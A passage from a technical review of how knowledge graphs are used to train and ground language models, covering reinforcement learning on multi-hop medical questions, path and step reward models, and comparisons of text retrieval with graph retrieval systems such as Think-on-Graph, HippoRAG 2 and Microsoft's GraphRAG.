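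Models trained with context triples beat those trained without them at every stage, even on these questions, which the question writer produced without any context. Before any repair or reinforcement learning, they outscored the repaired models trained without context. After both kinds of model had gone through the full process, the advantage ranged from almost nothing on three-hop diabetes questions to 1.7 points on five-hop gastroparesis questions. On a second set of tests, whose writer was given context triples, the advantage was 2.0 to 3.8 points.

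Reinforcement learning barely improved the unrepaired models. It added an average of 0.3 points across both sets of tests, both diseases and all three lengths, and accuracy fell in two cases. For the repaired models it added 1.8 points on average and at least 0.85 in every case. Fonseka and Jha conclude that once a model reliably knows the single facts, reinforcement learning can mainly teach it to combine them.

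Their numbers support only part of that explanation. Missing facts made up 1.4–2.3% of the triples. If they were spread evenly, about 7–11% of five-hop paths would contain at least one, which is close to the 8–10% of five-hop questions that the unrepaired models got wrong. Repair should then have removed most of those errors, but it lowered the error rate by only 0.1–1.7 percentage points. The repaired models answered almost every one-hop question correctly but still failed on 7–9% of the five-hop questions, either because they didn't combine the facts or because the questions were faulty.

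The results for the gastroparesis models with context are especially puzzling. Before reinforcement learning, the repaired and unrepaired versions scored within about 0.1 points of each other at every length. Afterwards they were 1.1, 1.2 and 2.1 points apart. Perhaps the extra rounds of fine-tuning prepared the model for reinforcement learning in a way that had little to do with the repaired facts. A control with the same number of extra rounds on randomly chosen triples would test this. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the run that started from the repaired version scored higher in all four pairs of training runs, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen.

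These results also contradict the idea that reinforcement learning helps most on long paths. Starting from repaired models, the average gain was 1.7 points at three hops, 2.0 at four and 1.8 at five. The five-hop gain was proportionally smaller because more errors were left to fix. Reinforcement learning removed 24–67% of the remaining errors at three hops but only 8–30% at five. These results are much better evidence than ICD-Bench provides because they use 8,000 questions per length instead of 225. Short-path training did carry over to longer paths, but less well as the paths got longer.

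The original Qwen3 had also scored 81–87% on the five-hop questions in the table without training on either graph, so any improvement from training was to a model that could already answer most of them.

### New combinations or old abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model new ways of combining what it knows. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly makes the model more reliable at things it could already do. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, an original 32B model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when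 each had 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 school-maths problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that a model could gain new reasoning patterns by training on a stronger model's output. By that account, fine-tuning on Gemini's traces may extend what a medical model can do, and the reinforcement learning that follows makes it use those abilities more often.

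Kansal and Jha present their four- and five-hop results as evidence against this view, but both sides expect accuracy on a single attempt to rise, so the results don't really test it. Pass@k wouldn't settle much on multiple-choice questions either, because with four options, sixteen random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. Someone would also have to check the reasoning.

The best evidence for new combinations comes from an artificial task. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that transform a string of text, with meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does. They then hid the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in a row, rewarding only right answers. In the test, the model had to combine functions that it had learned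 individually but never combined during reinforcement learning.

Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions produced almost no such improvement, and accuracy stayed below 25% with two functions and near zero with three or more. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems, its accuracy on chains of three never exceeded 2.6%.

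Work in mathematics fits this pattern. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of controlled maths problems, models trained with reinforcement learning on separate skills, without combined problems, often exceeded 69% on those skills but mostly failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that the answer to one feeds into the other. Adding these pairs to reinforcement learning raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4B model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30B model. Reinforcement learning for graph questions should therefore include some paths of at least two hops, as all the Princeton experiments do.

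Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested Yue and colleagues' objection more directly in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. They trained a model from scratch on simple chains of symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had seen. After reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with far more attempts. In this setting, at least, reinforcement learning did more than make existing solutions more frequent.

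Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Select and Improve*, a Microsoft-led study. They fine-tuned a 1.5B model to solve arithmetic puzzles of two to five steps by working forwards, backwards or either way, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles of six to nine steps. Models taught only one method levelled off at about 50–60%, while those taught both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suits which puzzle. The researchers saw no new methods appear. They also found that reinforcement learning carried over to harder puzzles only if it was done on puzzles harder than those used for fine-tuning.

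The medical experiments differ on that condition. Fonseka and Jha followed the recommended order, fine-tuning on one hop and then using mostly two-hop questions for reinforcement learning. Kansal and Jha used one to three hops in both stages, so on this account they should have seen little improvement on longer paths. Either the rule doesn't hold for medical questions, or part of their gain came from something other than learning to follow longer chains.

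A problem's shape matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and arrange the calculation in unfamiliar ways. The models learned shallow calculations with evenly divided parts first, and learned deep, lopsided ones later and less reliably. A graph path looks more like a deep, lopsided calculation, because each step depends on the one before.

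None of this requires a reward for the steps, since Yuan and colleagues and Abdulsalam and colleagues both rewarded only the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compared a right-or-wrong reward with a more detailed one and found similar results. But in these artificial tasks, a model can hardly reach the answer without doing the intermediate work. To find $f(g(x))$, for example, it has to work out $g(x)$ first, so checking the final answer also checks the steps. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question about a patient doesn't show that the model did the intermediate work, so a path reward could be more useful there, provided that the question really needs the whole path.

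## Judging which path and which step is right

The Princeton researchers know which path belongs to each question because a language model wrote the question from that path. Ordinary questions come with an answer but no path. A program can search the graph for paths that link the question to its answer, but it often finds several, and some of them lead to the answer only by coincidence.

One training question in Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a standard question set built on Freebase, asks what language people speak in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. These are three of the Freebase paths that lead to a correct answer:

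- *Khorshid* → circulation area → languages spoken there
- *Khorshid* → language of the newspaper
- *Khorshid* → circulation area → films about that area → language of those films

Only the first path follows the question. The second works because most newspapers use a local language, but it would fail for an English-language paper sold in Cairo. The third depends on which films Freebase happens to list. A model trained to treat all three as correct will learn patterns that give wrong answers on other questions.

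### Learning path scores from answers

The *Khorshid* example comes from Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward on Path*, who train a small model to tell such paths apart using only questions and their answers. They treat a path as a sequence of relations, so following it from a starting entity can retrieve one entity or many. For each question, a program collects every path that reaches an answer within two or three hops, plus a random sample of paths that don't. The model gives each path $z_i$ a score $s_i$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns that into a number between 0 and 1. The loss has two parts:

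$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\log\Big(\sum_{z_i\in B_a}\omega_i\,\sigma(s_i)\Big)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_{z_i\in\mathcal{Z}}\xi_i\log\big(1-\sigma(s_i)\big)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers that at least one path reaches, $B_a$ is the group of paths that reach answer $a$, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all candidate paths. The weights $\omega_i$ add up to 1 within each group and are larger for higher-scoring paths. $\xi_i$ is the share of non-answers among the entities that path $i$ retrieves.

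The first part of the loss requires only that each group scores well as a whole. Suppose a group contains two paths that reach the answer, with scores of 2 and −2. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.88 and 0.12. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, their weighted average is 0.87, which gives a loss of 0.14. If the loss treated each path as correct, the second path alone would add 2.13 to the loss, and training would push its score up. The second part of the loss lowers the scores of paths that retrieve wrong entities.

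Neither part can separate two paths that retrieve the same entities for a question. The model can still learn to score one higher because it also takes the question as input and trains on thousands of other questions. If the shortcut through the newspaper's language retrieves wrong entities for similar questions, its score for this question falls too. The trained model ranked the first *Khorshid* path highest, whereas GPT-4o, which labels paths in the rival system RAPL, chose the shortcut. A shortcut that retrieved the right entities throughout the training set would still score well.

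The method then uses the scores to train Llama 3.1 8B to write relation paths. Llama first learns to reproduce the answer-reaching paths in proportion to their scores. It is then trained with GRPO, where the reward for a path is $\sigma(s)$ if it reaches an answer and zero otherwise. At test time, Llama writes five paths for each entity in the question, a program follows them through Freebase, and GPT-4o picks the answers from the results. The method needs a language model to answer questions but not to label its training paths. It trains a retriever, whereas the Princeton path reward trains the reasoning model.

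Gao and colleagues compared their loss with two simpler ones, keeping the scoring model and candidate paths the same. They used CWQ and WebQSP, whose questions are easier and come from Google search logs. F1 is high only if a system returns most of the right answers and few wrong ones. The reference path comes from the formal database query supplied with each question. The last two columns cover development questions with more than one path that reaches an answer. All figures are percentages.

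| Training rule for the scoring model | WebQSP F1 | CWQ F1 | Reference path ranked first, WebQSP | Reference path ranked first, CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer-reaching path is correct | 75.9 | 57.5 | 69.8 | 33.9 |
| Answer-reaching paths should outrank the rest | 76.1 | 57.9 | 69.1 | 37.2 |
| Reward on Path | 81.9 | 62.8 | 88.3 | 70.3 |

Treating every path that reaches the answer as correct lowered F1 by 6.0 points on WebQSP and 5.3 on CWQ. Since only the loss differed, this is good evidence that paths that reach the answer by accident hurt performance. GPT-4o ranked the reference path first 83.3% of the time on WebQSP and 59.7% on CWQ, less often than the small model did.

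Choosing the path whose entities best match the known answers identified the reference path for 75.9% of WebQSP questions but only 21.3% of CWQ questions. CWQ questions often set several conditions, so the right path for one condition probably retrieves many entities that another condition excludes.

The comparison with other systems is less even because RPO-RAG, the best competing system trained only on answers, used a fine-tuned 8B model instead of GPT-4o to write its answers. It scored 79.5 on WebQSP and 61.2 on CWQ. The comparison of rewards in GRPO is more useful. Using the learned path score as the reward raised F1 by 1.1 and 1.3 points over the first training stage, while rewarding any path that reached an answer slightly lowered F1. The gains are small, but most of the Princeton experiments lack this kind of comparison with an answer-only reward.

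The penalty for extra entities can also apply to a good path, because any method that learns from answers inherits the errors in them. One WebQSP question is who Demeter's siblings were, and its only listed answer is Zeus. A path from Demeter to her parents and on to their children retrieves Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus, all of whom are her siblings in Greek myth. Gao and colleagues call this path spurious, and their formula would give it a $\xi$ of 0.8 because four of the five names are missing from the answer key.

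### Using a language model to choose the paths

*Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to clean the training data. A program collects the shortest paths between the entities in a question and its answers. It adds the immediate neighbours of both, because a shortest path can leave out something the question needs, such as the dates that show which of several possible answers came first. It then merges similar paths, which on GrailQA, another Freebase question set, cut the average number of candidates per question from 275 to about 14. The language model selects the candidates that together give sufficient and coherent evidence, and a retriever trains on their triples.

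When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, cleaning with the same model raised F1 on CWQ from 57.6 to 60.6. Cleaning with a small Llama model raised it to 60.1, so the judge does not need to be especially strong. The gains on WebQSP were smaller, 0.4 and 1.4 points, probably because its shorter questions allow fewer accidental paths. Keeping only the triples that both models chose did not help further.

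A retriever trained on 5% of the cleaned data also beat SubgraphRAG, an earlier system, trained on 80% of its own data. Cleaning accounts for only part of the difference, because Zou and colleagues also arrange the retrieved triples into chains before passing them to the answering model. For this retriever, on CWQ questions whose answers are in the graph, arranging the triples added 4.2 points and cleaning added another 2.0.

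Gao and colleagues object to language-model labelling mainly because of its cost, but they estimate that labelling the whole CWQ training set with GPT-4o using RAPL's method costs about $318, and WebQSP $22. Accuracy is a better argument for their approach, which beats Zou and colleagues' system by 3.1 points of F1 on WebQSP, though its 0.3-point lead on CWQ is too small to mean much. However, the language model can add facts that are not on any path to the answer, while Reward on Path can only choose among those paths.

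### Scoring each step

A path can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer. Process reward models can score each step separately, but programs often average or add the scores, so good steps make up for bad ones. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.63, which looks acceptable even though the middle step is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them gives 0.08.

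Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCPRM*, multiply, and add a measure of how well the path fits the question. The score after $k$ steps is

$$F_k=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log(1-p_t)+\log w_k$$

where $p_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is wrong, given the question and the path so far. The other quantity, $w_k$, lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how closely the types of entity on the path match those the question calls for. Neither term can rise above zero. If one step has only a 0.1 chance of being right, the total therefore stays at or below $\log 0.1$, however good the later steps are.

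Multiplying step probabilities alone would favour short paths, because each extra step lowers the product. The type term is meant to correct this. Suppose a question about breast cancer requires the sequence disease → gene → microRNA (a short RNA molecule that regulates genes). A path that stops at the gene might have one step with a probability of 0.9 and a type match of 0.4, giving a score of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A path with two steps at 0.9 each and a type match of 0.9 would score higher, at about 0.73.

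To train the type term, a language model extracts the expected sequence of types from each question and people review it. The target for $w_k$ is

$$\exp\big(-\lVert E(m_q)-E(m_\pi)\rVert^2\big)$$

where $E(m_q)$ and $E(m_\pi)$ are embeddings of the expected sequence and the path's actual one. The model also trains on pairs of sound and flawed paths. It learns to score the sound path higher both at the end and at the flawed path's first wrong step, so that a search can abandon bad paths early.

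In a test of choosing the better of two paths, the Llama 3.1 8B version was right 95.3% of the time on medical questions, 88.1% on legal questions and 81.9% on CWQ. An ordinary process reward model scored 91.8%, 86.7% and 80.2%. CRM, an earlier model that also multiplies step probabilities, scored about the same as the ordinary one, at 91.5%, 87.0% and 79.6%. This suggests that multiplying to keep good steps from hiding bad ones isn't enough, and that the match with the question's types accounts for much of the gain. The CWQ test also provides little evidence about accidental paths, because its flawed paths were made by randomly replacing an entity or relation in a sound one.

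Chen and colleagues then used the scores to guide a search through the graph. The right answer was among the top three for 85.0% of medical and 82.3% of legal questions, and came first for 73.3% of CWQ questions. The best competing methods, which prompt GPT-4o-mini without training it, were on average 1.18 points behind. The standard deviations were 1.9 to 3.3 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Removing either term from the score had a much larger effect. Results fell by 10 to 12 points without the step probabilities and by 7 to 13 without the type match.

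Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DPRM*, derive step scores without labelling any steps. They train one judge for graph paths and another for written traces, using direct preference optimization on pairs of good and bad examples. The graph judge's reward for a whole path $p$ is

$$r(p)=\gamma\log\frac{\pi(p\mid Q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p\mid Q)}$$

where $Q$ is the question, $\pi$ is the trained judge, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\gamma$ is a constant, here 0.05. A language model's probability for a path is the product of its probabilities for the steps. The logarithm therefore splits into a sum, and step $t$ contributes

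$$r_t=\gamma\log\frac{\pi(p_t\mid Q,p_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_t\mid Q,p_{<t})}$$

If training has made a triple four times as likely at that point, the step gains 0.07, and if training has made it half as likely, the step loses 0.03. The published formula for the step reward also includes the previous step's term, which doesn't follow from the accompanying definitions.

In training, a path counts as good if it leads from the question to the answer, and as bad if it contains a wrong entity, a wrong relation or a break in the chain. A path that reaches the answer by accident can therefore count as good, and the judge may learn to reward its steps. Deriving step scores from outcomes saves labour but doesn't solve the *Khorshid* problem.

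In DPRM, Wang and colleagues link the trace and the path in both training and use, but they don't separately score whether the two agree. Each judge trains on its own examples and the other's, which are converted from triples to text or from text to triples. During question answering, the graph judge picks the best of eight triples, which must all start from an entity in the latest step of the trace. A language model then writes eight versions of the next step from that triple, and the trace judge picks one. This keeps the trace and the path on the same entities, but a step could still misstate the relation between them.

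The reported improvement of up to 16.6% is relative and applies to one measure on CWQ, which rose from 62.6% for the best rival to 73.0%. F1 rose only from 59.4 to 59.9. The difference is probably due to the final prompt, which calls for as many answers as possible. Wang and colleagues call their measure Hit@1, but it counts a question as solved if a right answer appears anywhere in the response, so extra guesses can raise this score but not lower it, while F1 falls when they are wrong.

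The exchange of training examples mattered more than the alternating search. F1 on CWQ fell to 54.2 without the exchange, compared with 58.2 without the search. Existing general-purpose reward models that score steps did about as well as those that score only whole answers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the small number of steps in these questions.

### Judging medical paths

Recognising a good path might be easier than finding one, and a model that learns to recognise good paths might get better at diagnosis. Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Brittleness and Promise*, tested this idea on notes about intensive-care patients. A program extracted the medical findings from 326 notes and followed links in a version of the UMLS for up to two hops. It labelled a path correct if it ended at one of the patient's recorded diagnoses and incorrect otherwise. This produced 27,535 examples.

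Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned tasks such as picking the one correct path out of ten or filling in a missing step. Some training methods made the models good at judging paths, but this skill transferred only weakly to summarising a patient's diagnoses and answering diagnosis questions from MedQA.

The labels may be part of the reason. A model can pick the right path because its last entity is a plausible diagnosis for the patient, without checking the steps leading to it. If a note mentions diabetes and the diagnosis is anaemia, any two-hop path between them is labelled correct, whether it runs through kidney disease or through a symptom the two share.

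Kansal and Jha's approach suggests another explanation, that the judges lacked a graded curriculum starting with single facts and moving on to longer chains. None of the Princeton experiments tests this. Kansal and Jha train models to answer questions, not to judge paths, and they compare rewards and numbers of questions without varying the order of difficulty. Fonseka and Jha found that reinforcement learning helped more after they had repaired single facts, which is encouraging, but they too studied answering. A direct test would train the same judge on the same paths in graded and in random order, then compare the results on MedQA.

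*Lung-R1* (2026), a model for diagnosing lung disease, uses a stricter reward than counting the words on a path. Half of the reward depends on the diagnosis, a quarter on how many of the medical claims in the trace the graph supports, and a quarter on whether the relations run in the right direction. The direction check would penalise a trace in which anaemia causes kidney disease rather than the reverse. But if each part runs from 0 to 1, a wrong diagnosis with full scores on the other two parts earns as much as a right diagnosis with zero on both.

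A graph can also be used to score the diagnosis without checking the reasoning. Developers often train language models by having people rank several responses by preference, training a reward model to predict the rankings, and using its scores for reinforcement learning. *RLKGF* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the people and the reward model with a medical graph of diseases and the symptoms they cause.

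Their program finds the patient's symptoms in the graph, along with every disease connected to them, and scores each disease in two ways. The first is a random walk that starts from a symptom and updates its probabilities by

$$w' = c\,\tilde{A}\,w + (1-c)\,e$$

Here $w$ holds the probability of being at each entity, $\tilde{A}$ holds the probabilities of moving between them, and $e$ marks the starting symptom. At each step, the walk follows a link with probability $c$ and otherwise returns to the start. A disease scores higher the more often the walk reaches it. The second score measures how similar the disease is to the symptoms, using embeddings that a small neural network computes for each entity based on its neighbours. The reward for naming a disease is a weighted average of its two scores.

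Yan and colleagues tested seven small models on four sets of Chinese medical dialogues. They compared graph rewards with preference labels from GPT-4o-mini rather than people, so it is unknown whether the graph can match human judgement. Graph rewards raised accuracy by an average of 5.7, 10.7 and 8.4 points on the three public sets. On the fourth, a new set of 3,992 dialogues from hospital records, the average gain is 2.1 points based on the scores in their table, but they report 1.21 in the text.

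Supervised fine-tuning on the correct diagnoses generally gave better results than graph rewards on the dataset used for training, but it transferred worse to other datasets. When a 3B model was trained on one dataset and tested on another, graph rewards raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.2%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 36.8%. The rewards also depend on how complete the graph is. When Yan and colleagues used a graph containing only 53% of the relevant links, accuracy on one dataset was 52.4%. On childhood diarrhoea, for which the graph had a third of the links, accuracy was 25%.

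When the graph's links were complete, choosing the disease with the highest graph score gave the correct diagnosis for 80.5% of the hospital dialogues, compared with 38.0% for the best model trained on those scores.

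## Retrieving text or graph facts at answer time

A system can search a graph or ordinary documents for each question instead of training on the graph. The quality of its answer then depends heavily on what the search finds.

### Text retrieval, step by step

Vector Institute's *Enhancing RAG with Knowledge Graphs* describes a typical text retrieval system, which the Canadian research institute built to answer questions about companies' quarterly reports. It works in four steps:

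1. A program splits the documents into chunks of 512 tokens. Neighbouring chunks share 24 tokens, which makes it less likely that a sentence at the boundary loses its meaning.
2. A model computes an embedding for every chunk. This happens once, before anyone asks a question.
3. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the program ranks the chunks by how similar their embeddings are to the question's.
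4. The program puts the best five chunks in the prompt with the question, and a language model writes the answer.

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each promising chunk and reorders the list.

Text retrieval works well when one passage contains the answer. If someone asks what diabetes does to the kidneys, a textbook passage on diabetic kidney disease should rank near the top because it covers both subjects.

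### Why several hops are harder

*Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) gives an example of a question that a single search is likely to miss. The question is when the battle began at the birthplace of the performer of the album *III*. The performer is the drummer Stanton Moore, who comes from New Orleans, so the system needs a passage about the Battle of New Orleans. That passage probably doesn't mention Moore or his album. A search on the whole question is more likely to return passages about other battles, or about other things called "III".

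Even a good search often misses part of a chain. If it finds each needed fact with probability $r$, independently of the others, it finds all $k$ of them with probability $r^k$. For three facts at 80% each, that is

$$0.8^3=0.512$$

so the model gets the complete chain only 51% of the time. To get all three facts for nine questions in ten, the search would have to find each fact 96.5% of the time.

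Real searches aren't independent in this way. Later facts are usually harder to find because the question names only the start of the chain, and some questions are easy at every step. But the calculation shows why small improvements in search matter. *EAGR* (2026) compares how many of the needed passages different systems rank in their top five, using three sets of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. Text retrieval found 94.0% on HotpotQA, 76.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 71.4% on MuSiQue, the hardest set. HippoRAG 2, which links passages through a graph, found 95.9%, 91.0% and 76.2%. On MuSiQue, by the same formula, its advantage of about 5 points per passage would become 8 points in the chance of finding all three passages for a question that needs three (44% instead of 36%). Another graph-aware system in the comparison found only 20.9% of the MuSiQue passages, so using a graph doesn't guarantee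 better retrieval.

Text retrieval can also follow a chain without a graph. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) describes multi-hop dense retrieval, in which the program uses the first passage it finds to build its next query. For example, after finding a passage that names Stanton Moore, it can search for his birthplace.

### Searching an existing graph

A graph already contains the links between facts, so a program can follow them instead of relying on similar wording. It first matches the names in the question to nodes, a task called entity linking, and then collects the triples around those nodes. The search can return far too many triples. PrimeKG averages about 31 relationships per node, so a three-hop search from one node would cover nearly 30,000 paths.

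SubgraphRAG deals with this by scoring the triples near the named entities with a small neural network and putting the highest-scoring ones in the prompt. GNN-RAG uses a graph neural network, which computes numbers for each node from those of its neighbours, to estimate which nodes might be answers. It then gives the language model the paths leading to them. Both retrievers learn from example questions, but the language model that writes the answer needs no further training.

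Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, avoid training altogether by letting a language model direct the search. It uses beam search, which keeps only the few most promising paths at each step, three in their experiments. Their example asks which party has a majority in the country where Canberra is:

1. The model picks Canberra as the starting entity.
2. A program lists every relation linked to Canberra, and the model keeps "capital of", "country" and "territory".
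3. The program follows all three. The first two lead to Australia and the third to the Australian Capital Territory. Each leads to a single entity, so the model has nothing to choose between.
4. The model checks whether these facts answer the question. They don't, so the search continues.
5. The graph has no triple for Australia's majority party, but the program finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), and the model keeps it.
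6. The model decides that it can now answer, and names the Labor Party.

The model, not the graph, supplied the last step. It used what it had learned in training about Albanese's party and assumed that the prime minister's party has a majority. That is usually true, but it was false in Australia between 2010 and 2013, when Labor led a minority government. If the search reaches its maximum depth without finding enough information, the model answers entirely from what it learned in training. The method's accuracy therefore depends on both the graph and the model's knowledge.

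For $N$ paths and $D$ steps, the search needs at most $2ND+D+1$ calls to the model. Each step takes up to $N$ calls to choose relations, up to $N$ to choose entities, and one to check whether the facts are enough. The final answer takes one more call. With three paths and three steps, the limit is 22 calls.

The Canberra question needs two steps, for which the formula gives a maximum of 15 calls. The question takes at most ten, because the first step starts from one entity and involves no choice of entities. The first step uses two calls, the second uses up to seven, and the answer uses one. Picking Canberra out of the question takes an extra call that the formula doesn't include.

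The search improved accuracy substantially with the models of the time. On CWQ, the set of complex Freebase questions, ChatGPT scored 38.8% when it reasoned from memory and 57–59% with the search. GPT-4 went from 46.0% to 68–70%. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the model's choices with BM25, a standard word-matching method, which cuts the maximum number of model calls to four. ChatGPT's accuracy then fell from 58.8% to 51.4% on CWQ and from 76.2% to 58.7% on WebQSP, so the model's choices helped considerably even on simpler questions with few hops.

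Think-on-Graph was also slow. In *RJE*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 22.6 calls and 96.5 seconds per CWQ question. The original settings don't allow an average above 22 calls, so Lin, Jiang and colleagues must have used different settings or counted other calls too.

Their own method first retrieves ten likely paths and asks the model whether those are enough. It explores the graph only if they aren't, which cuts the average to 7.9 calls and 16.3 seconds. Accuracy on CWQ also rose, from 65.4% to 77.1% with GPT-4o-mini and from 35.5% to 71.5% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The larger gain with Llama suggests that small models are poor at directing a search by themselves. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because its retriever was trained on benchmark questions and answers, while Think-on-Graph had no training.

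Think-on-Graph 2.0, a 2024 successor, alternates between searching the graph for related entities and retrieving passages from documents about them. The model uses the passages to choose which entities to pursue and to judge whether it can answer. For the Canberra question, a document about Albanese could supply his party, so the model would not have to recall it from training.

### Building a graph from documents

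Most organisations have documents but no graph. A language model can build one by listing the entities and relations in each chunk of text, but it easily leaves something out. In one of Vector Institute's examples, a sentence reports Apple's gross margin as 44.3% in one quarter of 2023 and 43.3% a year earlier. The extracted triples link gross margin to the first number but not the second, so a program could reach the earlier margin only through a vague "compared to" link. The institute had hoped to store such values in the graph, but ended up leaving them in the text and using the graph to find the right chunks.

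Systems use the extracted graph in different ways. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, describe two of the best known:

- Microsoft's GraphRAG groups closely linked entities into communities, and a language model writes a summary of each. Its local search collects the facts and summaries around the entities in a question. Its global search uses only high-level summaries, which suits broad questions such as what an archive is mainly about.
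- HippoRAG 2 keeps the original chunks and uses the graph to choose among them. It finds entities related to the question and then spreads scores through the graph with a random walk, much like the one in Yan and colleagues' disease rewards. The prompt receives chunks of text, not triples.

KAG, another system of this kind, adds a human-written schema that specifies the types of entities and relations to extract. This reduces the number of vague or useless triples, but experts have to do more work before the system can answer anything.

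### What the comparisons found

The Vector Institute tested its graph system on 100 questions about technology companies' filings (Kore and Krishnan, 2026). One question was how much Apple's research spending rose between two quarters, which requires finding a number in each of two reports and subtracting. Only the exact number counted as right. With GPT-4o writing the answers, accuracy was 40% with text retrieval and 55% with the graph. With GPT-4o-mini, it was 36% and 56%. The article appeared in October 2026, but the experiments are older.

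The graph may not explain the whole gap in results. The institute added each report's title, such as "2023 Q3 AAPL", to the names of the graph's entities before embedding them. It also put the title at the top of each text chunk, but left it out of the chunk's embedding. Quarterly reports repeat much of the same wording, so the text search had little information for telling which quarter a chunk came from. Embedding the titles with the chunks might have closed much of the gap without a graph. The institute also tried a version of Microsoft's GraphRAG, without adjusting its prompts, and got only about 20%.

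Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, compared text retrieval with seven graph-based systems. They tested the systems on medical treatment guidelines and on novels from before the twentieth century, which models are less likely to have memorised than popular modern texts. They used GPT-4o-mini throughout. The accuracy score combines factual agreement with the reference answer and similarity to it in meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the text retrieval results include a reranker.

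| Questions | Text retrieval | HippoRAG 2 | Microsoft GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, single facts | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 |
| Novels, complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 |
| Novels, summaries | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| Guidelines, single facts | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Guidelines, complex reasoning | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Guidelines, summaries | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |

For single facts, plain text retrieval did about as well as the better graph system. HippoRAG 2 did much better than text retrieval on complex questions about novels, where a plot can connect people and events many chapters apart. Its lead on the guidelines was only 3.4 points, perhaps because guidelines put related facts close together. Text retrieval found 86% of the needed evidence for the guideline questions, compared with 64% for the novels.

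Xiang and colleagues also wrote their questions from entities and relations they had extracted from the documents. One question, which few readers would ask, is how an agreement between two characters relates to the perception of England's rulers. Questions made this way probably suit systems that search linked facts.

Han and colleagues used established question sets, which avoids this problem. They gave every system chunks of about 256 tokens, the same embedding model and the same answering models, and used GPT-4o-mini to build the graphs. Natural Questions mostly requires one fact per question, HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require several, and NovelQA mixes both kinds. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are scored by F1, which here measures word overlap between the answer and the reference, and MultiHop-RAG and NovelQA are scored by accuracy.

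| Retrieval | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG | NovelQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 57.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 56.5 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 53.0 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 39.2 |
| Triples with their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 37.8 |

Han and colleagues conclude that text is better for questions about single facts and graphs are better for questions that take several hops. This is a fair summary, but the differences between the best systems are small, and most of the gain on MultiHop-RAG comes from questions about the order of events, where accuracy rose from 30.7% with text to about 50% with HippoRAG 2 or Microsoft's local search. On the multi-hop questions in NovelQA, the three systems were effectively tied at 47.3%, 47.8% and 47.0%.

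The graph systems were worse than text retrieval at recognising questions that the documents couldn't answer. In MultiHop-RAG, the model correctly declined to answer 96.0% of these questions with text retrieval, 85.7% with HippoRAG 2 and only 19.3% with Microsoft's global search. Global search may have done so badly because a broad summary nearly always contains something that looks relevant. In medicine, this difference could easily matter more than a few points of overall accuracy.

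Retrieving bare triples did worst, scoring 25.0 on HotpotQA. The graph contained only about 66% of the answer entities. A better extraction model helps. Using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini to build the graph for Microsoft's local search raised accuracy on MultiHop-RAG from 71.2% to 75.1%, with Llama 3.1 70B answering the questions.

Text and graph retrieval also succeed on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of questions were answered correctly only with Microsoft's local search and 11.6% only with text retrieval. Putting both sets of results in the prompt improved on the best single method by 6.4% with the 70B model, but required running two searches.

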